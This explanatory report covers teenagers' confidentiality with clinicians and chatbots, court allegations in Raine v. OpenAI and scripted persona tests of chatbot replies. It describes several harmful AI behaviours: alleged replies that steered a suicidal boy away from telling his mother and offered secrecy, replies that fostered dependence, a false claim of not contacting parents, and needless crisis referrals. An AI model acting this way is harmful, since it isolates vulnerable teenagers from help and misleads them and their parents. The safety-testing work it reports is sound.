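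Teenagers were more likely to have disclosed to providers who had asked them directly. The question may have prompted the disclosure, or the provider may have asked because the teenager had already hinted at something. Even when asked, 17% to 36% of teenagers had not told a mental health provider and 20% to 45% had not told a paediatrician, depending on the behaviour.

Fox and colleagues then compared two ways in which a parent can find out from a therapist. In a joint disclosure, the therapist tells the parent with the teenager's permission or helps the teenager do it during a session. In a unilateral disclosure, the therapist tells the parent without permission or forces the teenager to do it. The researchers sorted 778 teenagers by experience:

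| What therapists had done | Teenagers |
|---|---|
| Never told a parent | 103 |
| Joint disclosures only | 155 |
| Unilateral disclosures only | 64 |
| Both kinds | 456 |

The 64 teenagers with only unilateral disclosures were the most likely to have later lied to a therapist or hidden things from one, and the least likely to expect to confide in one in future. Teenagers who had experienced both kinds of disclosure had also hidden more than those whose therapists had never told a parent, but were just as willing to confide again. A good experience may have offset a bad one, though the survey didn't record which came first.

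Teenagers who had experienced any unilateral disclosure most often said it had harmed them, citing less trust in mental health professionals, worse relationships with their parents and stronger urges to hurt themselves. Those who had experienced only joint disclosures most often reported no effect on their relationships or symptoms, and many said they had become more open in therapy.

Therapists are most likely to override teenagers who are in serious danger or refuse to involve a parent, and those teenagers might have trusted therapists less and felt worse whatever the therapist did. The survey also did not measure whether telling the parent had kept anyone safe. The finding about future disclosure depends heavily on the group of 64. The paper gives the share with any unilateral disclosure as 48%, but the table shows 520 of 778, or 67%, presumably because the total behind the lower figure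 includes teenagers whom the researchers could not classify.

The sample was also unusual. Among those who gave their details, 95% were female at birth, 64% were white and 13% were heterosexual. Of the teenagers who started the 45-minute survey, 56% finished it. The advertisements offered a chance to share experiences of therapy, which may have attracted people with complaints about it. The survey also excluded teenagers who had avoided treatment because they feared their parents would find out.

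### Naming the limits first

Under conditional confidentiality, the listener promises to keep what a teenager says private except in circumstances named beforehand, so the teenager can decide how much to say. *Adolescent consent and Generation Alpha* (Fazel, Soneson and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual English exception as "unless there are concerns about significant risk to yourself or others". Cheryl King, who runs studies with suicidal teenagers, said in *Protecting suicidal teens in research a daunting task* (Relias Media) that participants must know the limits when they sign up. "You don't want a big breach of trust," she said.

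A training case from the University of Washington, *Case Review Case of Jordan* (2025), illustrates the problem with explaining the limits of confidentiality late. Jordan, a teenager, has told a clinician about suicidal thoughts but has no plan or intention of acting on them. The clinician then explains the limits, and Jordan, who expects the parents to overreact, begs the clinician not to tell them. "I just needed to say it out loud to someone," Jordan says.

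If the clinician had explained this at the start, Jordan might have said nothing. The young people who signed the rewritten consent form apparently did hold back because of the warning. But a teenager who learns of the exception only after disclosing may feel tricked, and may warn friends.

The standard wording is also vague. A girl who thinks about dying most nights but has no plan can't tell whether she is a "significant risk", so she may assume the listener will tell her parents. Jones and Boonstra describe a small study in which high school students listened to a statement of conditional confidentiality. Of these students, 62% still believed that a doctor would tell parents about a sexually transmitted infection. Fazel and colleagues write that professionals apply the exception inconsistently and may break confidentiality more readily for a competent adolescent than for an adult. A more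 useful warning would give examples of what the listener would and would not pass on.

### Deciding whether to tell, and telling together

Clinicians generally agree that a parent should be told about an immediate danger, but many are willing to tell parents about much less serious risks. Fox and colleagues summarise a 2002 study by Rae and colleagues, who asked paediatric psychologists when it would be ethical to break confidentiality. The psychologists rated it "somewhat ethical" even when an adolescent had thought about suicide once, several months earlier. They considered it ethical in almost all circumstances when the adolescent had had such thoughts daily over the past year. They gave a past suicide attempt more weight than past thoughts, and recent or repeated attempts more weight still. Individual psychologists' ratings varied widely, so two teenagers who said the same thing could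 have their confidentiality handled differently.

For moderate risk, Fox and colleagues recommend that the therapist and teenager decide together what to share. Jordan's therapist might ask what happened the last time the parents "overreacted". The two could agree that the parents need to know about the suicidal thoughts but don't need to hear every complaint Jordan has about them. Jordan could then choose to tell the parents or to sit beside the therapist, who would tell them. As in the advice to Dan about his friend Ben, the teenager has a say in how an adult finds out, even if an adult has to be told.

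*Research with adolescents who engage in non-suicidal self-injury* advises researchers to call parents first when a minor is in imminent danger, but to contact the teenager's therapist, family doctor or a local clinic if telling a parent could raise the risk of suicide. When researchers reach a parent, they should explain that a questionnaire can't predict the future with certainty, say which answers worried them, and ask whether the child is already in treatment.

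Prinstein and Helms, two researchers cited in that paper, don't interview the teenager again before calling the parents. Such an interview has rarely changed the decision, and it is less reliable because their staff have no therapeutic relationship with the participants. An AI company doesn't know the teenager either. But the researchers usually met the parents when they asked for consent, and a person makes the call and can answer questions.

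### Deterrence against danger

The case for telling parents is strongest when a child could die. A parent can lock away medication, stay up with the child overnight and arrange treatment. In *Parents' understanding and motivation to take part in a randomized controlled trial*, the mother of a 16-year-old boy objected that researchers would not tell her what he said to them. She thought he was doing well but feared that "maybe he's hiding it better from me", and said she would blame the researchers if he killed himself. Spears and colleagues point out that teenagers who confide in no one may go untreated. Teenagers who confide in someone who keeps the secret but does nothing are in nearly the same position.

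The Society for Adolescent Medicine holds in *Confidential Health Care for Adolescents* (2004) that some adolescents will go without care if it isn't confidential. Fazel and colleagues studied 2,792 English secondary students who had wanted mental health support but not received it. Half (50.3%) said one reason was that they didn't want their parents to know, as did 62% of those who had self-harmed. This concern was also more common among students who had been maltreated (odds ratio 2.25), did not feel safe at home (1.94) or got on badly with the people they lived with (3.46). A message to a parent could put some of these students in new danger.

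Based on the percentages that Ruiz-Canela and colleagues quote, about 80 of 1,000 young people promised confidentiality would report suicidal thoughts, compared with about 10 if the researchers warned them that their parents would be told. The warning would let the researchers inform those 10 families openly, but they would not learn about the other 70 young people.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the listener can do with a confidential disclosure. A therapist who hears from all 80 can assess them, treat them and persuade many to involve a parent. An anonymous questionnaire provides no help, so losing 70 answers does more harm to the data than to the children. An AI assistant is somewhere in between, because it can respond and encourage the teenager to tell someone but can't examine or treat anyone. The case for keeping its conversations private therefore depends heavily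 on whether that encouragement works.

Parents may later learn about help that a teenager first sought privately. Jones and Boonstra describe a study of minors on their first visit to a family planning clinic, 41% of whom said their mothers knew. That share rose to 58% after six months and 72% after 15 months. Some mothers had guessed rather than been told, and waiting that long may not be safe for a girl in danger of suicide. But for a teenager like Jordan, who has distressing thoughts and no plan, taking a few days to prepare to tell a parent could be better than an immediate call.

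None of these studies establishes whether telling parents prevents or causes deaths. The evidence that parental notice deters disclosure is fairly strong, because a randomised experiment, changes in the law and several surveys all suggest that it does. How much it deters teenagers from disclosing suicidal thoughts is much less certain, because the only large difference in behaviour comes from a trial that changed its consent form partway through.

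### From a clinic to a chatbot

Parental notice could deter teenagers more with chatbots than in the clinic surveys, because they lose less by closing an app than by leaving a clinic. The clinic may be the only place where a girl can get a prescription, which helps explain why many said they would keep going even if their parents found out. A teenager who dislikes a chatbot's rules can open another chatbot in seconds, or keep using the same one for homework without mentioning her problems. Deterrence could also be weaker with chatbots, because teenagers may forget a warning they clicked through when they opened the account.

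An alert from a company's software to a parent also resembles a unilateral disclosure more than a joint one, unless the teenager gets a chance to take part. Jordan could plead with the clinician, explain what the parents were like and suggest an aunt instead. An assistant could have the same conversation before anyone sends anything, at least when the danger isn't immediate. The English pupils were more at ease with outside professionals, which is also a reason to consider recipients other than parents, although those pupils were thinking about a well-being survey, not a message sent late at night.

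Timing is harder for an assistant than for a clinician, who can explain the limits of confidentiality at the start of a first appointment. Teenagers would soon stop noticing a warning at the start of every chat about algebra, and one that appears after "I want to die" comes as late as it did for Jordan. The assistant should probably explain the limits when a conversation first turns personal, before the teenager has said the most serious thing. If a boy types "can I tell you something", the assistant can tell him in two sentences what stays private and what doesn't. Many teenagers will give no such opening, so the company would also need to explain the rule when they create an account and keep it somewhere they can find it later.

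## Surveys and court records of teenagers confiding in chatbots

Estimates of how many American teenagers confide in chatbots range from about one in eight to nearly three in four. Much of that gap comes from differences in how surveys word the question.

The highest figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology. Nearly three in four had used an "AI companion", which the questionnaire defined broadly as something to chat with about your day or talk through feelings with. ChatGPT and Claude counted if a teenager used them that way, but homework helpers did not. Robb, who co-wrote the report, told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers might have confused companions with ordinary chatbots, which would inflate the figure.

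A later survey gives some reason to share that suspicion. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) surveyed Americans of the same ages in September and October 2025. The sample was 1,458 teenagers and their parents, Courthouse News reported, and 64% of the teenagers had used a chatbot for any purpose. The share who use chatbots as companions can't be larger than the share who use them at all, so either the two samples differed a good deal or many teenagers in the first survey were thinking of something other than companionship. When Pew asked about particular uses, 16% had chatted casually with a chatbot and 12% had turned to one for emotional support or advice.

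*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21, of whom 13.1% said they had ever sought advice or help from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. The question did not use the term "emotional support", which a teenager may not apply to asking a chatbot how to calm down before an exam. In November 2025 the team asked a new sample a similar question that added stress to the list of feelings, and 19.2% said they had.

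Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for its first annual census of AI use. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) reports a result from the Rithm Project, which asked American teenagers about "personal and relational support". The review *Digital Media Use and Psychosocial Health among Adolescent Boys and Young Men* includes a British figure.

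| Survey | Who answered | What they had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| British survey in *Digital Media Use and Psychosocial Health* | Male internet users, 16–24 | Used generative AI in the past year | 87% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | Americans, 9–17 | Used AI of any kind | 86% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | Americans, 9–17 | Used a chatbot | 67% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Americans, 13–17 | Used an AI companion | Nearly three in four |
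| Pew Research Center | Americans, 13–17 | Used a chatbot | 64% |
| Pew Research Center | Americans, 13–17 | Had a casual conversation with a chatbot | 16% |
| Rithm Project, in Hopelab | American teenagers | Used AI for personal and relational support | 18% |
| Pew Research Center | Americans, 13–17 | Got emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues, early 2025 | Americans, 12–21 | Sought advice or help when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
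| McBain and colleagues, November 2025 | Americans, 12–21 | Sought mental health advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |

The British survey covers general use by young men, so it is no guide to how many British teenagers confide in a chatbot.

Both surveys by McBain and colleagues include young adults, who raise the totals. Without the 18- to 21-year-olds, the rate is about 8% among those aged 12 to 17 in the first survey and about 16% in the second. The rate among the young adults rose only from 22.2% to 24.1%, so minors account for most of the increase. The second paper dates the first survey to 2024, but the first paper gives February and March 2025, which means the rate among minors roughly doubled in about nine months. Some of the increase may come from the new wording or from a change in the panels that supplied the respondents.

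The rise also seems to consist mostly of occasional users. Among those who had asked for advice, 65.5% did so at least monthly in the first survey, compared with 42.8% in the second, in November. The share of all respondents who asked at least monthly barely changed, from 8.6% to 8.2%.

By late 2025, somewhere between one in eight and one in five American teenagers had turned to a chatbot for some kind of personal support. That range is more useful to a company for planning than three in four. It is still a poor guide to how many teenagers are in danger, because one who is upset about a quarrel and one who wants to die would both answer yes to every one of these questions.

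### What the chatbot replaces

A teenager who tells a chatbot about her trouble might otherwise have told a friend, an adult or a professional, or kept it to herself. She loses nothing by telling the chatbot if she would have kept quiet, and it may help her find the words. But if she would have told a friend who then fetched a teacher, she has lost an important way to get an adult's help.

The surveys are most informative about how chatbot use relates to professional care. In November 2025, 27.7% of the young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had also asked a chatbot for advice, compared with 19.2% of the whole sample. The difference remained after McBain and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and other characteristics. Their percentages imply that about three in ten chatbot users had seen a physician about their mental health in the past six months, so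 those users had not replaced professional care altogether. But young people in treatment probably have more to ask about, so some of them could still have seen a doctor less often because they had a chatbot. The result also doesn't show whether chatbots replaced care for the other seven in ten, some of whom needed no doctor and some of whom had no way to see one.

The best evidence on whether children turn to chatbots instead of adults concerns whom they would ask first. *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help* (Prothero, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of 9- to 17-year-olds in the 2026 census would take a schoolwork problem to a chatbot before a trusted adult. For questions about their health or body, the share was 12% overall and 27% among those who used AI every day, according to the La Mirada Lamplighter (2026), which reported on the same census. Daily users may have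 come to rely on the chatbot, or children who dislike asking adults may have become daily users. These figures cover only whom children would ask first, so a boy who asks a chatbot about a lump may still ask his father. The order may not matter much for a lump, but it might for suicidal thoughts if talking to the chatbot takes away the urge to talk to an adult.

It is much harder to tell whether young people who confide in chatbots would otherwise have talked to friends or to nobody. Of those who had used a chatbot for mental health advice, 63.3% had told nobody about using it. This figure doesn't show how many confided only in a chatbot, because the question didn't cover whether they had told anyone about the problem itself. A girl could have told her best friend about her panic attacks without mentioning that she had also asked ChatGPT about them. Those who did tell someone about the chatbot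 were more likely to have told a friend than a trusted adult, and surveys find the same pattern for distress itself.

Parents often don't know that their child uses a chatbot, so they have no reason to ask what the child tells it. CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* reports that 51% of parents in the Pew survey said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. More than four in ten children in the census said that no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety.

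Some of the reasons teenagers give do suggest that without a chatbot they might well tell nobody. According to Education Week's account of the companion survey, teenagers use companions to talk through problems they would not take to someone close to them. This fits with the fear of burdening people, and with the teenager who liked being able to "rant guilt free". Hopelab collected reasons from young people who go to AI for emotional support "instead of humans". Their answers help explain why someone would make the swap, but can't show how many people do. McBain and colleagues suggested low cost, immediacy and the appearance of privacy as reasons, but had not asked about them.

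To find out what a chatbot replaces, researchers would have to follow the same teenagers for months and see whether those who start confiding in one then tell fewer people. The repeated surveys don't do this. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) describes a plan to recruit new groups of children each year, which will show whether habits change across the country but not whether a particular child withdraws from her friends. McBain and colleagues also used a different sample for their second survey. A cheaper improvement would be to ask each user about the last problem they took to a chatbot and whether anyone else knew about it by the end of that week.

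On current evidence, chatbots seem to add to professional care for a sizeable minority of users, but nobody seems to have measured how they affect friendships. The evidence that they may sometimes displace a parent comes mainly from individual cases revealed in lawsuits.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry and chemistry homework. The companion survey's definition would not count this as using a companion. Within about three months, he was writing to it about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In *Written Testimony*, his father, Raine (2025), told a Senate subcommittee that ChatGPT had "spent months coaching him towards suicide".

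In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC give their version of the conversations. Its claims are allegations, and the lawyers chose which messages to quote. According to the complaint, Adam wrote in late 2024 that he felt neither happiness nor sadness, and ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to explore his feelings further, without suggesting that he see anyone. When he wrote in December that the thought of suicide calmed him, ChatGPT allegedly replied that many anxious people take comfort in imagining an "escape hatch".

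The complaint's most relevant allegations here concern other people in Adam's life. When he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT allegedly answered that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". In March he told ChatGPT that nobody else knew he had attempted suicide, and it thanked him for his trust. In the passage the lawyers quote, ChatGPT does not suggest that anyone else should know.

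Two days later, by the family's account, Adam tried to get his mother to notice an injury without mentioning it. He told ChatGPT that she hadn't remarked on it. It replied that this would feel like confirmation of his worst fears, and added, "You're not invisible to me." Later that week he described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health. ChatGPT allegedly told him that it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. He then wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room "so someone finds it and tries to stop me". ChatGPT asked him not to, and proposed making their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you".

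If these messages are representative, Adam wanted his family to find out and was looking for a way to let them. A classmate who had taken teen Mental Health First Aid would have known to refuse to keep the secret and to help him choose an adult to tell. ChatGPT came close to helping him choose when it offered to "think through who might be safest" if he ever wanted to talk to someone in real life, much as the course advises. But it then offered to "keep it just here, just us" as an alternative, which undid the good advice by presenting secrecy as an equally sound choice.

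#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a court filing reported by Claims Journal (2025), the company's lawyers said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted "selective portions of his chats that require more context". The company gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed, according to an update that December.

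The objection has some merit. In the exchange about leaving a sign in his room, the complaint joins two sentences of ChatGPT's reply with an ellipsis. The missing words might have been filler, or they might have urged him to call someone, and readers of the complaint can't tell which. The lawyers read the request in ChatGPT's reply as a plea for secrecy, but out of context it could also be a clumsy attempt to get something dangerous put away.

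However, the sides agree more than their language suggests on two important points. The complaint also quotes Adam as saying that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The family's lawyers accept that ChatGPT sometimes gave crisis resources and made "gentle suggestions to reach out for help", but object that it then continued the conversation. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot could refer a boy to a hotline 100 times and also tell him not to confide in his mother. A company would not detect that advice by counting crisis referrals.

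The complaint alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. Replies that named a suicide hotline would presumably count toward that total, so it doesn't show how many of the mentions were harmful. A more telling allegation is that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, while the chatbot's stored memory recorded that the user was 16. If that is right, nobody at OpenAI stepped in, even though the company had the information a person would have needed to do so.

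### The other cases and where they stand

Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, reports in its *Case Update* that California's courts have grouped the Raine case with suits from several counties over GPT-4o, the model that Adam used. A single court in San Francisco will handle the steps before trial. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved the team of lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). That decision was not a ruling on what ChatGPT did.

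In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced another suit against OpenAI, over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, which it expects to join the San Francisco group. A North Carolina couple have also sued Google over Gemini, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a laptop from her school. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports their claim that Gemini drew a healthy girl into a "life-threatening obsession" and coached her in planning suicide. The case moved to a federal court in California in November 2026, which again decides only where the case will be heard. The school laptop makes this case different from Adam's because parents may have little say over an assistant that a school provides.

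An older case that got further began when the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had died sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) noted that a judge let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim. The companies being sued agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed the evidence.

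Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, many of them to parents. The states also object to how OpenAI collects children's data and to design features that they say build dependency. Florida's suit raises similar concerns, and as of mid-October Bernard and Hendrix expected nine state courts to consider many of the same claims in parallel.

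State suits that accuse companies of misleading parents may be easier to win than the families' suits. A family has to connect a chatbot's replies to a particular death, while a state mainly has to show that what the company told parents was inaccurate. A court could therefore rule for the state without deciding why any particular teenager died. Such a ruling would matter for how companies describe their safeguards, but it would add little to what is known about teenagers in distress.

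### Reading a lawsuit as a case report

The Raine transcripts could serve the same purpose as a medical case report, which describes a drug reaction that nobody has reported before. If its facts are right, one report is enough to show that the reaction is possible and to alert other doctors to it. If the quoted messages are authentic and the context doesn't change their meaning, an assistant trained to suggest crisis resources also discouraged a suicidal boy from confiding in his mother. Designers would have reason to fix that fault without waiting for a second death.

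Lawsuits don't show how common such failures are, partly because some failures never come to light. The Raines learned of the conversations only when they searched Adam's devices after he died. Other families may never unlock the phone, or may find the conversations but be unable to face years in court.

It is even harder to establish whether a chatbot caused a suicide attempt. Some teenagers who attempt suicide will have confided in a chatbot by coincidence. McBain and colleagues cite a 2023 federal survey in which 9.5% of American high school students reported a suicide attempt. If about 16% of minors have asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and the two are unrelated, roughly 15 students in every 1,000 would have done both. The true overlap is probably larger, since unhappy teenagers have more reason to do either. So if a teenager talked to a chatbot and then died by suicide, that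 alone is weak evidence that the chatbot was responsible.

What the chatbot wrote is better evidence of its effect than the sequence of events. A reply that argues against telling a parent could plausibly remove a chance of rescue, while help with chemistry could not. OpenAI relies on Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts, which make it unlikely that ChatGPT was the only cause. But they don't show that it made no difference, because a bad reply matters most for a boy who is already in danger. A jury may eventually have to decide, on the balance of the evidence, whether it made a difference in Adam's case.

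Since Adam's death, OpenAI has added parental controls and released newer models than GPT-4o. Testers can check whether those models would answer him differently, without waiting for a trial, by writing to them as a sixteen-year-old who is thinking of telling his mother.

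## Scripted tests of what chatbots reply to teenagers

### How a scripted test works

To learn how a chatbot would answer a suicidal sixteen-year-old, testers pose as one. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes how its researchers adopt a teenage persona, imitate the way young people write, and, where possible, use an account registered to someone of that age. A single-turn test consists of one message and one reply. In a multi-turn test, the conversation continues, and the persona can reveal the problem gradually. The researchers often send the same message more than once because chatbots don't always answer it the same way.

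A test also needs a standard for a good reply. "I want to die, my mum found my report card" could be a joke or a disclosure, so the same reply might look alarmist or careless depending on how one reads the message. In the more careful tests, clinicians decide which messages call for a referral before anyone sees the replies. Testers then check each reply against a list, which might include naming a hotline, or grade its quality.

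Scripted tests involve no real teenagers, and their conversations usually end within an hour or two. Adam Raine, by contrast, wrote to ChatGPT for about seven months.

### ChatGPT before and after August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, classifiers, settings and interface features for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) compares replies from before and after the launch. The researchers tested ChatGPT on teen accounts from 13 July to 17 August and sent the same messages again between 25 August and 28 September, for a total of more than 4,000 messages.

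The set included 390 different messages about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

| What the reply contained | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
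| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of those three resources | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |
| At least one question | Nearly all | 13% |
| A question at the very end | 28% | 2% |

The headline finding was that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, because 26% of the later replies contained none of the three resources. But a trusted adult did not count as a resource, and only 6% of replies did not encourage the teenager to talk to one. At least three quarters of the "missed" referrals must therefore have included that advice, which is the main thing the Signs of Suicide course teaches students.

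The fall from 77% to 74% is also small, about six replies if each message received one, and could easily be due to chance. The ten-point fall in the share of replies that named a hotline is less likely to be due to chance. That share dropped from 63% to 3% for messages about depression, from 44% to zero for mood, from 25% to zero for mania and from 64% to 32% for psychosis, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. Such large changes in opposite directions seem more likely to come from new instructions about when to name a hotline than from a general decline in quality.

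For a teenager who is depressed but in no immediate danger, a parent or counsellor may well be more useful than a crisis line, although the psychiatrists had judged that these messages warranted a crisis resource. The result for suicide and self-harm is more worrying, because the share of replies that included a hotline fell from 88% before the launch to 77% after it, while the share with any resource stayed at 88%. A girl who is afraid of her father, or whose parents are asleep, may have no adult to tell at that moment. A reply can suggest an adult and also give a hotline number.

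#### The missing questions

Before the launch, ChatGPT's questions were mostly safety checks, such as whether the teenager was feeling faint. Afterwards they almost disappeared. Common Sense Media points out that when one message said a friend had said goodbye and stopped answering, the reply should have asked where the friend was. The loss matters because a direct question may make a young person more willing to disclose suicidal thoughts.

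A year earlier, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) had criticised chatbots for ending replies with follow-up questions that kept teenagers talking, so OpenAI could fairly complain of mixed messages when ChatGPT was criticised for asking too few safety questions. The two criticisms are compatible, because a question like "Do you want to talk more about this?" prolongs the conversation without helping to establish, as "Have you taken anything?" does, whether the teenager needs an ambulance. But a company that cut down on both kinds of question would satisfy the first criticism and invite the second. After the launch, ChatGPT asked few safety questions but still made offers such as "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing", which it wrote to a persona with signs of psychosis.

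#### Harder words and unneeded referrals

Replies became about half as long after the launch but harder to read. On the matched mental health messages, the average reading level rose from grade 8.1 to grade 9.7 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which estimates an American school grade from the length of words and sentences. The share of replies at ninth-grade level or above rose from 35% to 64%. One reply in a psychosis conversation used the word "phantosmia", which means smelling something that isn't there. A frightened thirteen-year-old might not understand from such a reply that she should see a doctor quickly.

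ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 messages about ADHD, though the psychiatrists judged that none of the messages warranted one. Common Sense Media worries that teenagers who see needless referrals will stop reading them. That is plausible, but some of the 27 replies may have been sensible if suggesting a doctor counted as a resource here, as it did in the main comparison.

#### Sounding like a friend

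OpenAI's published rules prohibit its models from suggesting to users under 18 that the models have personal feelings. The researchers tested this with 168 messages about everyday life and relationships, and found little change after the launch. Asked for its favourite colour, ChatGPT answered, "Probably deep blue". When a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," both before and after the launch. ChatGPT reliably suggested a trusted adult when the risk came from another person, such as a stranger online, but rarely did so when the worry was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

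Common Sense Media also objects to phrases such as "I'm glad you told me", because they imply feelings. This objection is debatable, since Erika's Lighthouse teaches students to say almost the same thing to a friend who has confided in them, and teenagers who fear judgement might take a reply without it as disapproval. "You don't have to stop talking to me" is much harder to defend, because it contradicts the advice of the teenager's friends.

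Two other replies concerned secrecy. On an account registered to a 16-year-old, with parental notifications on, ChatGPT replied that it would not contact the parents. That could mislead a teenager about who might learn of the conversation, a misunderstanding clinicians try to prevent by first explaining the limits of confidentiality. In another conversation, a tester described signs of psychosis, then claimed to be joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it all. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, but it also recommended talking to an adult.

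#### What the comparison can bear

The assessment also found strengths. ChatGPT generally did not help with suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and the clinical reviewers thought much of what it wrote about mental health was sound. It refused to help one 13-year-old persona hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother, and repeatedly advised her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician.

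The main weakness of the comparison is that the two rounds took place at different times. If OpenAI also changed the underlying model between July and late September, the new teen settings may not explain the differences. The researchers did not calculate how closely their scorers agreed, and they ran every test from the San Francisco Bay Area. They also tested only text, so the results may not apply to a teenager who talks to ChatGPT aloud.

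ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. The organisation rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it, so the funding clearly did not lead to a favourable verdict. But Common Sense Media is also an advocacy group, and a harsh finding helps its campaign. It let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors but gave the company no say over the conclusions.

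OpenAI responded that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work in practice. It objected most specifically to the same assessment's tests of parental alerts and age prediction. On referrals, the company said its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*).

Both findings could be right. The number of hotline displays can rise because more teenagers write about suicide, even if each message is less likely to prompt one. Real teenagers also send a different mix of messages than the testers did. If they write about drugs more often, the rise in hotline displays for substance use could outweigh the fall for depression.

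### When the trouble comes out slowly

The assessment from November 2025 covered ChatGPT with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Meta AI with Llama 4. Researchers from Common Sense Media and psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab posed as teenagers, each with one of 13 kinds of mental health problem. When a tester said plainly in a single message that they wanted to die, the assistants generally gave a crisis line and encouraged them to tell an adult.

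All four chatbots did worse when the warning signs were spread over a longer conversation. Gemini congratulated a persona with symptoms of psychosis on an invention she believed could predict the future. Meta AI recognised a possible eating disorder, but dropped the idea as soon as the persona blamed an upset stomach. Claude was better at connecting scattered signs. It became more insistent as one persona described sudden, drastic decisions, and kept urging the teenager to see a counsellor. The report gives examples rather than failure rates, so it doesn't measure how much better Claude was.

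Indirect wording could cause an assistant to miss self-harm even in a short conversation. Education Week reports that ChatGPT directed a tester to mental health resources when the message used an explicit term for self-injury, but recommended pharmacy products for the skin when the tester described it in milder words. Many teenagers would use the milder words because they are embarrassed or don't regard what they do as self-harm.

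*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of longer conversations, and it uses much newer models. Twelve clinicians helped design it, partly by writing cases based on their experience treating adolescents. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the teenager in each case and adapted its messages to the chatbot's replies. When the chatbot suggested outside help or refused a request, the researchers continued the conversation in two versions, one in which the teenager accepted this and one in which the teenager did not. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then scored the chatbot's replies against 22 criteria.

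Mock and colleagues ran 32,555 conversations with 18 versions of current chatbots. In about half, they told the chatbot that the user was 13 to 17 years old and instructed it to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people and avoid emotional dependence. The overall failure rate was 43.3% without these instructions and 24.9% with them. Without them, GPT-6.1 Sol did best, at 14.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst, at 62.4%. On the criteria about acute danger, the failure rates with the instructions were 10.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, 12.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 30.2% for Gemini 4 Argon.

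The instruction worked well against behaviour it expressly discouraged, and failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. But the chatbots still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where they arose, the same rate as without the instruction. The criteria also required a chatbot to check for injury and suicidal intent after recent self-harm, and failures there stayed close to 75%. The failure to ask safety questions is therefore not limited to one product launch.

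#### When the teenager says no

Teenagers in distress often refuse the first suggestion of help. A refusal raised the failure rate on emotional dependence by 17.6 percentage points in conversations without the added instruction, and by 1.6 points in conversations with it.

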